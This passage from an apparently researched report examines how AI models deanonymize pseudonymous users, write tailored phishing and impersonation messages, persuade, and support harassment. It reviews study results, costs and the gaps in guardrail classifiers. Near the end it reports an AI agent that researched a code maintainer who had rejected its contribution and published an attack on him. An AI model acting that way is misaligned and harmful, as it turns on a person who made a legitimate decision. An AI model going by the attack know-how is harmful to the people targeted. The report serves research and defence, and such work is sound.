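The researchers are more confident that their error rates apply to other profiles. They argue that a well-calibrated attacker should not guess wrong more often about an average internet profile than about the profiles in their tests. That argument is harder to accept for the open-web test, because every account in it belonged to someone whose name and career were already online.

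### When most accounts have no match

Suppose an attacker runs the agent on 1,000 accounts, but only 100 of the owners can be found because the others have left nothing public that connects their names with their posts. If the agent performed as it did on Hacker News, it would name 67% of the findable owners correctly and make a wrong claim about 7.4% of all accounts (25 out of 338 in the test).

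The attacker gets 67 correct names and 74 wrong ones. Precision is 67 / (67 + 74), or about 48%, compared with 90% in the test, even though the agent performs no worse. If only ten of the 1,000 owners could be found, precision would be about 8%.

Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for this. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match and *R* the recall. Let *W* be the rate of wrong claims about accounts with a match, and *U* the rate of claims about accounts without one, all of which are wrong. Then:

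precision = π*R* / (π*R* + π*W* + (1 − π)*U*)

The example sets both *W* and *U* to 0.074, but the Hacker News test measured only *W*. The true value of *U* could be lower, because an agent that finds no good candidate may give up, or higher, if the agent names the closest match anyway.

Lermen and colleagues measured *U* for the split Reddit histories by adding 5,000 users who had no counterpart in the pool. They report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, an attacker who accepted only the most confident matches could identify at least 9% of the matchable users with 90% precision.

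A test with 5,000 unmatched users is far too small to show that an attacker would reach 90% precision when only 100 in a million accounts have a match. The attacker would name nine of those 100 correctly, so 90% precision would allow only one wrong name among all the other accounts. If the true error rate were one in 5,000, the attacker would get about 200 wrong names along with the nine right ones.

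Confidence scores can still help an attacker considerably. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) found that the share of correct names rose from 18–45% overall to 89–97% among high-confidence claims. But the right confidence threshold depends on how many accounts have a match, which an attacker seldom knows. The University of Oxford (2025) describes a mathematical method for assessing how identification techniques perform at scale, which it suggests could help explain why some AI techniques do well in small case studies but misidentify people in real conditions.

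### The people wrongly named

A wrong match is likely to be someone who resembles the right person. In the one top-rated match that Li rejected, the agent had found papers by a group that overlapped heavily with the likely authors and did very similar research. If an agent misidentified Ines, it might well name another night worker at the pharmacy, perhaps one who also has a dog and a child at the local school.

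The resemblance that caused the mistake would also make it hard to refute. The colleague can truthfully say that she never wrote about the housing scheme, but the man with the grudge has a list of facts that fit her. She can't delete the comment because it isn't hers, and if he doesn't explain his reasoning, she may not know which account he thinks she owns. Her best defence might be to say who wrote the comment, which would expose Ines.

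Attackers have little reason to avoid such mistakes. A scammer who sends 1,000 messages loses almost nothing if half of them use the wrong name. Someone who posts a name in an angry group chat may never learn that it was wrong, and the other members see the name without the confidence score. None of these experiments tracked what happened to people after a false match, so it is unknown how often false matches lead to harm.

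### A change in cost

Lermen and colleagues see the change as more in how much work it takes to identify someone than in whether it can be done. Daniel Paleka, one of the team, says in CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* that if someone's safety depends on nobody spending hours or days investigating them, "this security model is now broken". The hours are an estimate of how long a human would need, not the result of a timed comparison on the same profiles.

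At $1 to $4 per account, the 1,000 searches in the illustrative example would cost $1,000 to $4,000, or roughly $15 to $60 for each correct name. Hardly anyone would hire an investigator to look into 1,000 strangers. Investigators also tend to start with some reason to think the target can be found. Cheap searches make it practical to try everyone, including the many people who can't be found, so they produce more wrong names as well as more right ones.

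Models sometimes identify people in anonymized data when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables, one of them anonymized, that had exactly one person in common, and asked an ordinary analytical question that required both tables. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of these cases and GPT-5 in 13%. Adding an instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's rate to 7% but made it slightly worse at the task. The tables were artificial and had only ten records each, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in real work.

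People who take precautions may be much harder to identify than those in the experiments. But Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told CyberScoop that people who want to stay pseudonymous shouldn't all have to become experts at evading a determined adversary.

Lermen and colleagues think the most effective short-term measure is for platforms to restrict access to their data, for instance by limiting how fast software can collect posts. AI companies can also monitor for misuse, but summarizing a profile or ranking candidates looks much like ordinary work. Limits on bulk collection would make searching for thousands of people at once more expensive, but they would do little for Ines, because a neighbour can copy her five posts by hand.

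## Writing messages tailored to one target

The man with the grudge can get facts about Ines by copying her posts, but he still has to turn them into a message that will hurt her. A language model can write one in seconds. How well it works depends on which facts the model uses, who reads it, and whether the reader can tell that parts of it are wrong.

### What a model takes from a profile

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) sorts the useful material in a person's posts into location, relationships, interests, sentiment and events, and treats writing style separately. A message draws on the topics someone cares about, the people around them, when things happen in their life, their mood and the way they write. Ines's posts contain a little of each. She supports a housing scheme, has a son, works nights, sleeps badly and argues sharply.

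| What the model takes | Threat | Smear | Impersonation | Scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Shows which opinion provoked the sender | Attaches a false story to something she really did | Keeps to subjects she writes about | Supplies a reason for writing |
| Relationships | Implies that the sender could reach her family or employer | Suggests who would be most shocked | Suggests who would trust a message from her | Suggests a sender she would trust |
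| Timing | Shows knowledge of her routine | Places the story when she has no witness | Fits what she is doing that day | Arrives when she expects such a message |
| Emotional state | Plays on an existing worry | Presents a bad mood as instability | Matches her recent mood | Exploits grief, stress or excitement |
| Writing style | Adds little, beyond quoting her own words | Makes an invented quotation sound like her | Carries most of the deception | Makes a supposed friend sound right |

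A scam email can match the target's own tone, which is what Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues asked their models to do, or it can copy the style of the person who supposedly sent it. Copying the sender requires samples of the sender's writing, so a scammer could use posts by Ines's sister to deceive Ines.

### 17,916 emails from 200 Instagram profiles

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues randomly picked 200 of 10,000 public Instagram accounts and collected up to 20 recent posts from each, 3,268 in all. GPT-4o described the images. Five models then had to combine details from a person's posts with one of seven kinds of deception, such as a tempting offer, a false alarm, a romantic approach or a message from a supposed colleague.

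Three of the models were commercial (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku) and two were open-source (Llama 3.3 and Gemma 7B). All five were several generations old by late 2026. They could decline to write an email if the posts contained too little information. Together they wrote 17,916 emails, about 90 per profile, for less than a cent each, and the team sent none of them.

According to Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts per person. They base this mainly on entropy, a measure of how varied the words in a text are:

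H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the text made up of the word x. Dividing H by log₂ n, where n is the number of different words, gives a score between 0 and 1. If one word makes up half of a text and two others make up a quarter each, H is 1.5, log₂ 3 is about 1.58, and the score is about 0.95. For the Instagram users, the average score rose steeply over the first three posts, and by the tenth, each new post changed it by less than 0.01.

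This shows that later posts barely change the mix of words, but they may still reveal something new. Each additional post mentioned an average of about 0.6 people, places, organisations or similar items that had not appeared before. The estimate also doesn't come from comparing emails written from five posts with emails written from fifteen. It is better evidence of when a typical person's posts start to repeat than of how many posts an attacker needs, since a single post can be enough if it mentions something the attacker can use.

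Three language models then judged every email on eight yes-or-no questions, and the majority answer counted. No model judged its own work. Their verdicts matched those of human annotators on about 98% of 1,200 labels. Depending on the model that wrote them, 75% to 92% of the emails counted as personalized, and 57% to 88% had a credible sender. Of 3,937 real phishing emails reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, 8.6% counted as personalized and 15.4% had a credible sender.

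The choice of comparison explains part of this gap. A panel of models had selected the 3,937 emails from a sample of 6,000 because they seemed targeted and personalized, but the judges found only 8.6% of them personalized. Most were probably mass mailings. The result shows that a model with access to someone's posts will use them, while most phishing in circulation does not draw on the target's posts. It doesn't show whether a model does this better than a human fraudster who has studied the target.

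People also found the generated emails less suspicious than real phishing. The team recruited 70 Americans online and showed half of them three generated emails and the other half three real phishing emails. Everyone also saw two harmless messages from the archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company. On a suspicion scale from 1 to 5, the generated emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing averaged 4.44. The harmless messages averaged 3.11 in the first group and 2.83 in the second. The first group rated the generated emails slightly less suspicious than the harmless ones, which could easily be because an old office email meant for somebody else may look odd to a stranger.

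### One or two true details

None of the raters was an intended target of the emails, and the screenshots they saw had no personal identifiers. They could judge whether the sender seemed to know the recipient, but not whether the details were right.

A profile typically mentioned eight or nine distinct people, places, organisations and similar items, while the emails mentioned between 17 and 50. Only one or two details in the emails, such as a hobby or a recent trip, came from the person's posts. The model drew the rest from general knowledge or made them up.

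Suppose an email to Ines mentions her greyhound, then refers to a local greyhound club, its secretary and a walk she supposedly joined last spring. A stranger might find the email convincing because it is so specific, but Ines would know she had never been on the walk. She would find it harder to disprove an invented discount at a pet shop from memory. The models' inventions therefore damage a scam most when they concern the target's own life, and the raters could not have recognized those inventions.

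This also casts some doubt on the personalization figures. The instructions allowed a "yes" only for emails with multiple personal details about the target. If the models usually took only one or two details from the posts, the 75–92% range probably overstates how personalized the emails were. Suspicion tended to be lower when an email seemed more personal, but that correlation also reflects how the email looked to strangers.

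### Finding an address and writing to its owner

In an earlier study, people rated emails that models had written for them. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash in summer 2024, with and without web access. They asked the models to collect contact details, write posts in someone else's name, and write phishing emails.

For the first task, the models started with only the names of ten universities. GPT-4o, with tools for searching and opening web pages, listed 570 computer science professors and found email addresses for 95.9% of them, office addresses for 91.2% and phone numbers for 71.4%. Claude found 612 professors and did about as well overall. Gemini refused. The abstract calls the 95.9% figure precision, but it is closer to recall, because the agent had five attempts per professor and needed only one correct answer.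 Collecting one person's details took nine seconds and cost about two cents on average.

Universities publish these details so that people can contact their staff. A hospital pharmacy has less reason to list its night workers, so Ines's phone number would probably be harder for an agent to find than a professor's.

For the second job, the models wrote social media posts in the names of 50 professors. Some posts recommended AI research, and others made the more controversial claim that language models are highly secure against misuse. Three models then voted on whether the professor had written each post. They accepted 93.9% of GPT-4o's posts about AI research when it could search and open pages, and 75.5% when it couldn't. For the posts about security, the figures were 73.5% and 40.8%.

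The judges agreed with human reviewers more than 90% of the time on a sample of these verdicts. But the experiment included no genuine posts for comparison and no judges who knew the professors. The lower scores for the controversial claim matter if someone wants to smear Ines, because the forger would want her to appear to say something she never would, and readers may be more doubtful of that kind of post.

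For the third job, 60 people each read seven emails that the models had written starting from only that person's work email address, then said what they would do with each email.

| Model and type of email | Participants who said they would click the link |
|---|---|
| Claude, no web search | 13 of 60 (21.67%) |
| Claude, with search | 16 of 60 (26.67%) |
| Claude, with search, asking the reader to update a login | 20 of 60 (33.33%) |
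| Claude, with search, sender from another institution | 28 of 60 (46.67%) |
| GPT-4o, no web search | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| GPT-4o, with search | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| GPT-4o, with search, asking the reader to update a login | 15 of 60 (25%) |

In the study, 46.67% of participants said they would click on one of the seven emails. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that the agents "boosted click rate" by 46.67%, but this figure is not an increase, and nobody actually clicked on anything. Using a sender from another institution added 20 percentage points compared with Claude's ordinary email. Kim and colleagues suggest that people were less familiar with other organisations' addresses and so less able to spot a fake.

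Adding web search persuaded three more people to click when Claude wrote the emails and six more when GPT-4o did. These numbers are small, and the participants knew they were evaluating emails, so field experiments that count real clicks are a better guide to how many people would fall for them.

The study is still valuable because the participants could check the details. Academic researchers usually found something accurate, and at most 12.1% said that nothing in a given email matched their own information. Among people in other jobs, that share reached 40.7% even for emails written with web search. Search increased the number of people in this second group who would click on GPT-4o's emails, but not on Claude's. Ines is more like this group, and a model given only her work address may be able to write little about her.

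### Imitating one person's writing

An attacker can give a general-purpose model a few samples of someone's writing and ask it to imitate the style, or can fine-tune a small model by training it further on that person's text. The first approach requires almost no skill but often works badly.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026), six models each read three reviews by an Amazon customer and wrote another in the same style about a different kind of product. The 100 customers had unusually consistent styles. Software converted the reviews into embeddings designed to capture authorship, and an imitation succeeded if it was as close to the originals as two reviews by one person usually are. The success rate was 0% for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

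Gemini did much of this by copying. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews had 743 exact sentence matches with the samples, compared with 58 between the customers' own reviews. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) and *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) also conclude that prompting models is a poor way to imitate an ordinary writer. More elaborate attacks can do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which open models fooled authorship software in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

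Fine-tuned models imitate a person better than prompted ones, and fine-tuning is cheap. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people had three-minute text chats with someone they knew or with a model posing as that person. The best fine-tuned model, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights and a searchable memory of the person's past, passed as human in 44.44% of chats. The best prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed in 25%. Participants judged the real people to be human in only 70.53% of chats. A version trained on 500 examples did about as well as Claude, and Shi and colleagues put the computing cost at under $5.

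Even less text may be enough for email. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) describes an experiment in which Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on about 75 of a person's emails. Readers who were looking for fakes still judged more than half of its emails genuine. The training takes a few hours on a graphics card that costs about $1,200.

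How convincing an imitation is depends heavily on who reads it. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Five strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer preferred some of the artificial replies to the real ones, but seven acquaintances picked the real reply most often. Training helped the model sound like the volunteer in small talk, while retrieving old messages helped it express the volunteer's opinions.

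A small study suggests that acquaintances can also be fooled. The system in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) drew on ten years of one researcher's messages. When the system and the researcher's friends competed to impersonate the researcher, people who knew the researcher chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system competed with the researcher, they correctly chose the researcher in 13 of 20. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from guessing.

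These three experiments with acquaintances used private messages, which an attacker with only public posts wouldn't have. Ines's five posts are far too few to train a convincing imitation. She would be in more danger from a former partner who had kept years of her messages. Iofinova and colleagues describe this kind of attack, in which an acquaintance poses as the victim to resign from a job or confess to stealing from a friend. They also point out that when a scammer impersonates someone, the person imitated is a victim too, along with the recipient.

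### What guardrail classifiers catch

Many AI services screen requests with a guardrail classifier, a separate model that labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested three classifiers on 1,750 requests for tailored phishing emails. GPT-4 had written the email for 82% of these requests, and its built-in moderation had blocked the rest.

| Classifier | Caught by default | Caught with a policy describing the attack | Caught when the classifier also had to give evidence for each warning sign |
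|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 12.1% | 84.3% | 69.0% |
| WildGuard | 19.2% | 96.0% | 98.7% |
| LlamaGuard | 0% | 92.7% | 82.5% |

The classifiers could recognise most of these requests once they had a description of what to look for. They had no such description by default, and a request for a friendly note about somebody's hobby contains little that looks dangerous. Emails built around a false alarm were generally easier to catch than the others, probably because they mention a threat.

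The policy may also block harmless requests. It treats a request as unsafe if it shows any of four signs: extracting details from social media, combining them with a type of deception, imitating someone's style, or producing a ready-to-send message with elements of impersonation. A request for help with a birthday speech based on a friend's posts would show the first sign. The detection rates above come only from malicious requests, so they don't measure how often the policy would block harmless ones.

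The team also trained its own classifiers. One caught 96% of the malicious requests in a test set and raised no false alarms, but the harmless requests in that set were for ordinary office emails, so the test didn't show whether the classifier could distinguish a scammer from a friend who had read the same posts. A second classifier, which checked requests as they built up sentence by sentence, wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless fragments.

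Some requests for impersonation may contain no warning sign. Iofinova and colleagues asked five models for an angry resignation letter and a confession of theft, both apparently in the user's own name. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined both. The other four wrote them, though ChatGPT first asked for confirmation of the resignation letter. People do write such letters for themselves, and a model can't tell from the request whether the user is the person whose name goes at the bottom.

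Web access sometimes made models more likely to help. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and Claude refused to write emails asking for login details or money when they had no web access, but wrote them in most cases when they could search. Models may have changed since 2024, but this result is another reason to test them with search switched on.

### From fraud to intimidation

All of this evidence concerns fraud and forgery. None of the studies measured whether a message frightened its recipient or damaged anyone's reputation, and separate benchmarks cover harassment.

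Finding an address, choosing a detail and writing a fluent paragraph take almost the same work whether the message is meant to deceive or to frighten. Guardrail classifiers probably have similar weaknesses in both cases. They may catch an open threat more easily than a friendly lie, but a message that only mentions Ines's greyhound and her night shifts contains no open threat to detect.

Suspicion ratings and click rates do not measure how well an intimidating message works. Unlike a scam, such a message depends on Ines noticing that the sender has researched her, and the sender may not want her to click on anything or even reply.

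Having few true details also limits intimidation less than it limits scams. A scammer has to avoid mistakes about anything Ines can check, but one accurate sentence about the nights she spends away from her son may be enough to frighten her, whatever else the message contains. Obvious inventions might reassure her a little by showing that the sender is partly guessing.

The most important readers of a smear are people who know Ines slightly or not at all. The raters in the Instagram study were poor substitutes for the targets of a scam, but they resemble these readers more closely, because neither group can easily spot false details. But the raters were judging whether an email looked suspicious, while a neighbour who reads that Ines leaves her child alone at night has to decide whether to believe an accusation.

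## How much AI and personal detail add to the harm

A neighbour who believes that Ines leaves her child alone at night might also have believed a cruder story, written in ten minutes without AI or any mention of her job. Judging how much worse off AI and personal details make Ines requires separating two effects that usually occur together. Personal details may make a message more effective, whoever writes it, and AI may make such messages easier to produce or more common, whether or not the details help.

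### Phishing emails sent to real inboxes

The best evidence on personal detail comes from two field experiments that counted clicks on links. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 people in and around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its compulsory phishing training.

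| Type of email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 4.1% (written by a person), 3.7% (written by AI) |
| Tailored by a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, then checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |

In the smaller experiment, people were more than four times as likely to click on a tailored email as on a generic one, but the generic email was adapted spam, so its writing and pretext also differed. A better comparison is with the human experts' emails, which used only a person's broad situation and offered a place in a cross-disciplinary research project, something that would interest many academics. For the AI emails, GPT-4o searched the web for each person's projects, interests and collaborators, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a message around them. Both kinds had a 54% click rate, so the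 extra detail made no visible difference once an email gave a plausible reason for writing.

With about 25 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. By a standard calculation, the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. A formatting fault also expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those emails clicked, which implies that only 5 of the other 13 (38%) did. The personal details may also have mattered to readers. About 40% of the people in the AI groups said personalization made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

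Czybik and colleagues had far more participants. They started from each employee's email address and found public information about 4,010 people. Small models on the team's own hardware read the first five search results, wrote a profile, picked a suitable sender and composed an email. The team concludes that this method almost triples the click rate compared with generic phishing.

That comparison overstates the effect of personalization. Most people who got the generic emails had no public information attached to their address, and they may differ in other ways from colleagues who did. The team also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

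| Public information found | Tailored by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | Not possible | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, the click rate for AI-tailored emails was about one and a half times that of the AI's generic email and roughly twice that of the human-written generic email. These ratios are rough because each generic figure in the first three rows comes from only about 100 people, but they are a fairer estimate than "almost triples".

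The people with the most information online were the least likely to click on a tailored email. Czybik and colleagues suggest this is because the models paraphrased long profiles and lost the concrete details. Their measurements only weakly support this, since the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. Prominent academics may instead receive more invitations from strangers and ignore more of them. Either way, having little information online, as Ines does, did not protect people in this test.

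A senior researcher in phishing and security wrote the human-tailored emails, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each person. The researcher used the same information as the models and got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails. So personal details can add a lot if they are chosen well, and these models selected them less well than an expert did. The models were small enough for an attacker to run privately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's better result in the other experiment is consistent with a stronger model closing the gap. Both experiments used models well behind those of late 2026.

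The overall click rates also reflect what people expected. The volunteers were expecting marketing emails related to their work, while the university had warned its staff about phishing a week before the first message arrived.

### Personal data in political arguments

Experiments have found different effects of personal data on persuasion. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a political or social question for ten minutes with another person or with GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

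With this information, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of moving a participant towards its side than a human opponent who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than that same human opponent's, a difference that could be due to chance. The information therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about 49% (1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49). Human debaters did no better with the information than without it.

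Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found a much smaller effect from personalization among 76,977 British adults who talked to one of 19 models. They tried three ways of personalizing the conversation. One gave the model the person's starting opinion and reasons for holding it, and the other two used that information and nine other facts about the person to train the model or to select its replies. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive.

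Part of the disagreement comes from units, since 49% higher odds can be a modest shift in opinion. The estimate is also imprecise, because Salvi and colleagues ran only 150 debates of each type, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data was barely statistically significant (P = 0.04). Small experiments with barely significant results tend to exaggerate the effect.

The studies also used different tasks. Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to defend, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to become more attached to that side. Some of GPT-4's advantage may therefore come from not provoking this reaction. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about their own opinions and let them talk for up to ten turns. A model without a profile could learn a good deal about someone in that time, so a profile may have added less. GPT-4 had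 fewer chances to learn about people in the debates, where it wrote only a sentence or two at each stage.

Another experiment held the facts constant and changed only how the AI presented them. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the personalized messages changed attitudes no more than a single generic message. This fits the larger study, in which supplying information mattered more than tailoring the argument to the person.

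The closest test of tailoring from public posts ran from November 2024 to March 2025, when University of Zurich researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to comment in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. For some posts, a model first inferred the writer's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 18.0% of the tailored comments changed the writer's mind, compared with 16.8% of those based only on the post being answered. The experiment had only 478 usable observations across three conditions, so the gap of 1.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

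Both kinds of AI comment did much better than ordinary human replies, which succeeded 2.7% of the time. But the system wrote 16 candidates for each comment and posted the one that another model judged best, and few human commenters put in that much effort. The AI also posed as invented people. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that became public and found that 42.9% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. They classed 46.1% as targeting the reader's identity, but this included general remarks about groups such as teenagers or Americans. It isn't possible to tell which of the released comments used a profile, so neither figure measures how often the AI drew on a person's posting history.

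The effects may be even smaller outside a survey or a debating forum. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot argued against users' opinions on universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation in a survey. The two tests differed in openness as well as setting, so the setting alone may not explain the tenfold gap.

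### Why a detail can matter more in a threat

The persuasion experiments mostly used broad categories. Knowing that Ines is a woman who favours public housing does little to improve an argument about bus routes. The phishing experiments instead used specific facts about people's work to make it seem natural that a stranger had written to them.

An intimidating message may include personal details solely to show Ines that someone has studied her. A small effect of personalization on political opinions is therefore weak evidence about its effect in threats, and the phishing results are only slightly more relevant.

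### Time and cost per target

The evidence that AI saves time and money is much more consistent. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the AI's work by hand for four people, and spent about 23 minutes per person on research and 10 on writing. The automated system did both for about four cents per email. It found correct and sufficient information in 88% of cases, the right person but little useful information in 8%, and the wrong person in 4%. Czybik and colleagues reported that each email cost about three cents and took about 45 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with seven minutes for the human.

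The saving can make an unprofitable scam profitable. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful scam brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. Expected income per email is then:

$136 × share of recipients who click × 0.0235

By this calculation, an expert's email brings in about $1.73 and an AI's about $1.72. The estimated time per email is 30 minutes for an expert and about one minute for an attacker using AI, so the expert takes in about $3.50 an hour and the attacker using AI about $103, before costs. In this model, AI increases revenue only by increasing the number of emails sent.

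The 2.35% conversion rate comes from ordinary online marketing, because nobody has a reliable figure for phishing. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system takes 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000. An attacker in a country with average global wages would recover that after about 9,900 targets, or about 2,800 with a higher conversion rate of 7.9%.

These calculations apply to swindlers. The man with the grudge has one target and isn't trying to make a profit, so half an hour of research is unlikely to deter him. But if he wanted to frighten all 300 people who have publicly supported the housing scheme, researching them by hand at 34 minutes each would take 170 hours. Using an AI model at four cents each would cost $12. If 4% of the profiles were about the wrong person, about 12 of the messages would describe someone else's life.

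It is harder to show that attacks have become more common because AI makes them easier to tailor. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing incidents rose by more than 200% between 2019 and 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT's release. Neither field experiment counted attacks by real criminals.

### People who have used AI against someone

Recorded cases are better evidence of what abusers do with AI than of how often they do it. The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a campaign against an Australian activist group that wanted violent video games taken off sale. One member received hundreds of harassing posts, including AI-made images of her death. Some videos showed her wearing a dress she owns.

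The dress had appeared in a newspaper photograph a few years earlier. Her harassers therefore had public images of her face and clothing, which they used AI to turn into realistic scenes of violence. Without AI, they could still have written death threats or edited photographs of her by hand, but convincing videos would have taken much more skill and time. Some of them also claimed to have used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to work out how to find the women at home and in local cafés. If that is true, a search engine might have given them the same information more slowly. The claim could frighten the women even if it was false.

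In 2023, somebody sent a Florida judge a video showing the murder of a character who looked and walked like her, most likely made with the character editor of a commercial video game. Such threats can be made without generative AI, but it has removed most of the work. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who studies manipulated media, told the newspaper that copying a person's likeness used to require a large online presence and now takes a single profile picture. Cloning a voice once took hours of recordings and now takes less than a minute of audio.

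In July 2025, a lawyer in Minneapolis said that Grok had given an anonymous social media user detailed instructions for breaking into his house and attacking him. Anyone determined enough could have written such a plan without AI. But by the lawyer's account, Grok gave a finished plan for attacking a named person to someone who might otherwise never have gone beyond an insult.

A stalker in Massachusetts put his victim's personal details into chatbots, which then posed as her. Because he supplied the details, the chatbots saved him no research. Stalkers could already publish fake profiles or advertisements in a victim's name, but they had to answer the replies themselves. A chatbot can answer for them, holding many conversations at once and at any hour.

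Some attacks need very little personal information. In swatting, a caller reports a false emergency so that armed police go to someone's home or workplace. One serial swatter used simulated gunfire to suggest that a gunman was outside a high school in Washington state, and the school locked down for 20 minutes. A group representing US state attorneys general said in 2025 that AI had "significantly intensified the scale, precision and anonymity" of swatting. AI makes the false evidence in such a case more convincing, but the caller needs only an address, which is often easy to find without AI.

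Jaidka and Ahmed cite AI companies' threat reports on covert influence campaigns that misused the companies' language models to write comments and create fake personas. Some of these campaigns failed to gain an audience. Such campaigns are a different problem from a message aimed at one person, but a group could use the same tools to surround Ines with critics who appear independent. People could do this without AI, but they would need enough willing participants or a lot of spare time.

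Company reports can cover only what a company detects on its own service. Czybik and colleagues ran their whole tailoring system on local models because a cautious attacker would, and no AI company would have seen it. Court records cover only cases where the victim comes forward and somebody can identify the abuser. These gaps make it hard to estimate marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what a search engine, people-search site or human could already do. The extra harm seems to come from realism and volume in the Australian case, and from AI doing the work of impersonation in the Massachusetts case. It isn't clear in either case that AI found a fact the abuser couldn't have found alone.

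### Fear, silence and withdrawal

No published study appears to have measured whether AI-tailored intimidation makes people more afraid, or leads them to stop posting, give up a campaign or leave a job. The Australian activist found the threats traumatic despite her years of experience in internet activism, and she spoke of "weird little details that make it feel more real". Her first-hand account is good evidence that a true detail can hurt, but it can't show how she would have felt about the same images with a different dress.

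The way platforms respond may also silence people. The activist said that X removed some of the abuse but repeatedly told her that other posts depicting her violent death broke no rules. When she posted some examples herself, X temporarily locked her account for gratuitous gore. A study of how many victims stopped posting would have to separate those who chose to stop from those whose accounts were locked.

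The Zurich experiment hints at how people react to being profiled. Users did not notice the AI accounts during the four months they were active. When the moderators revealed the experiment, users objected to the profiling as well as the deception, even though the comments were ordinary arguments that threatened nobody.

Researchers can send people harmless phishing emails as an experiment, but they can't ethically send realistic threats. They could instead interview people who have already received threats, although those who had withdrawn from public activity completely would be the hardest to find. They could also compare messages with and without true personal details, and check whether the recipients' public activity changed afterwards.

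Such a study would need to record behaviour as well as feelings. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes experiments in which changing an AI's emotional style or apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy without consistently changing how they donated to charity. Fear may not reliably predict behaviour either. Ines might be badly frightened and keep arguing for the housing scheme, or be only slightly uneasy and decide not to post another comment.

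## AI agents that targeted a person unasked

In all the cases above, a person chose the victim and then asked an AI model for help. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun seems to have chosen its victim itself. It published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code.

### The rejected code

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib and had noticed a way to make it slightly faster. He described the change on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and left it for a beginner to make. The task was labeled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says that describing and measuring the improvement took longer than writing the code would have.

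MJ Rathbun submitted the change. Shambaugh saw that the contributor was an agent and closed the request, because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code and because an agent would gain nothing from the practice. The agent then went through his past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him, and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog. It linked to the post under the closed request, where other contributors would see it.

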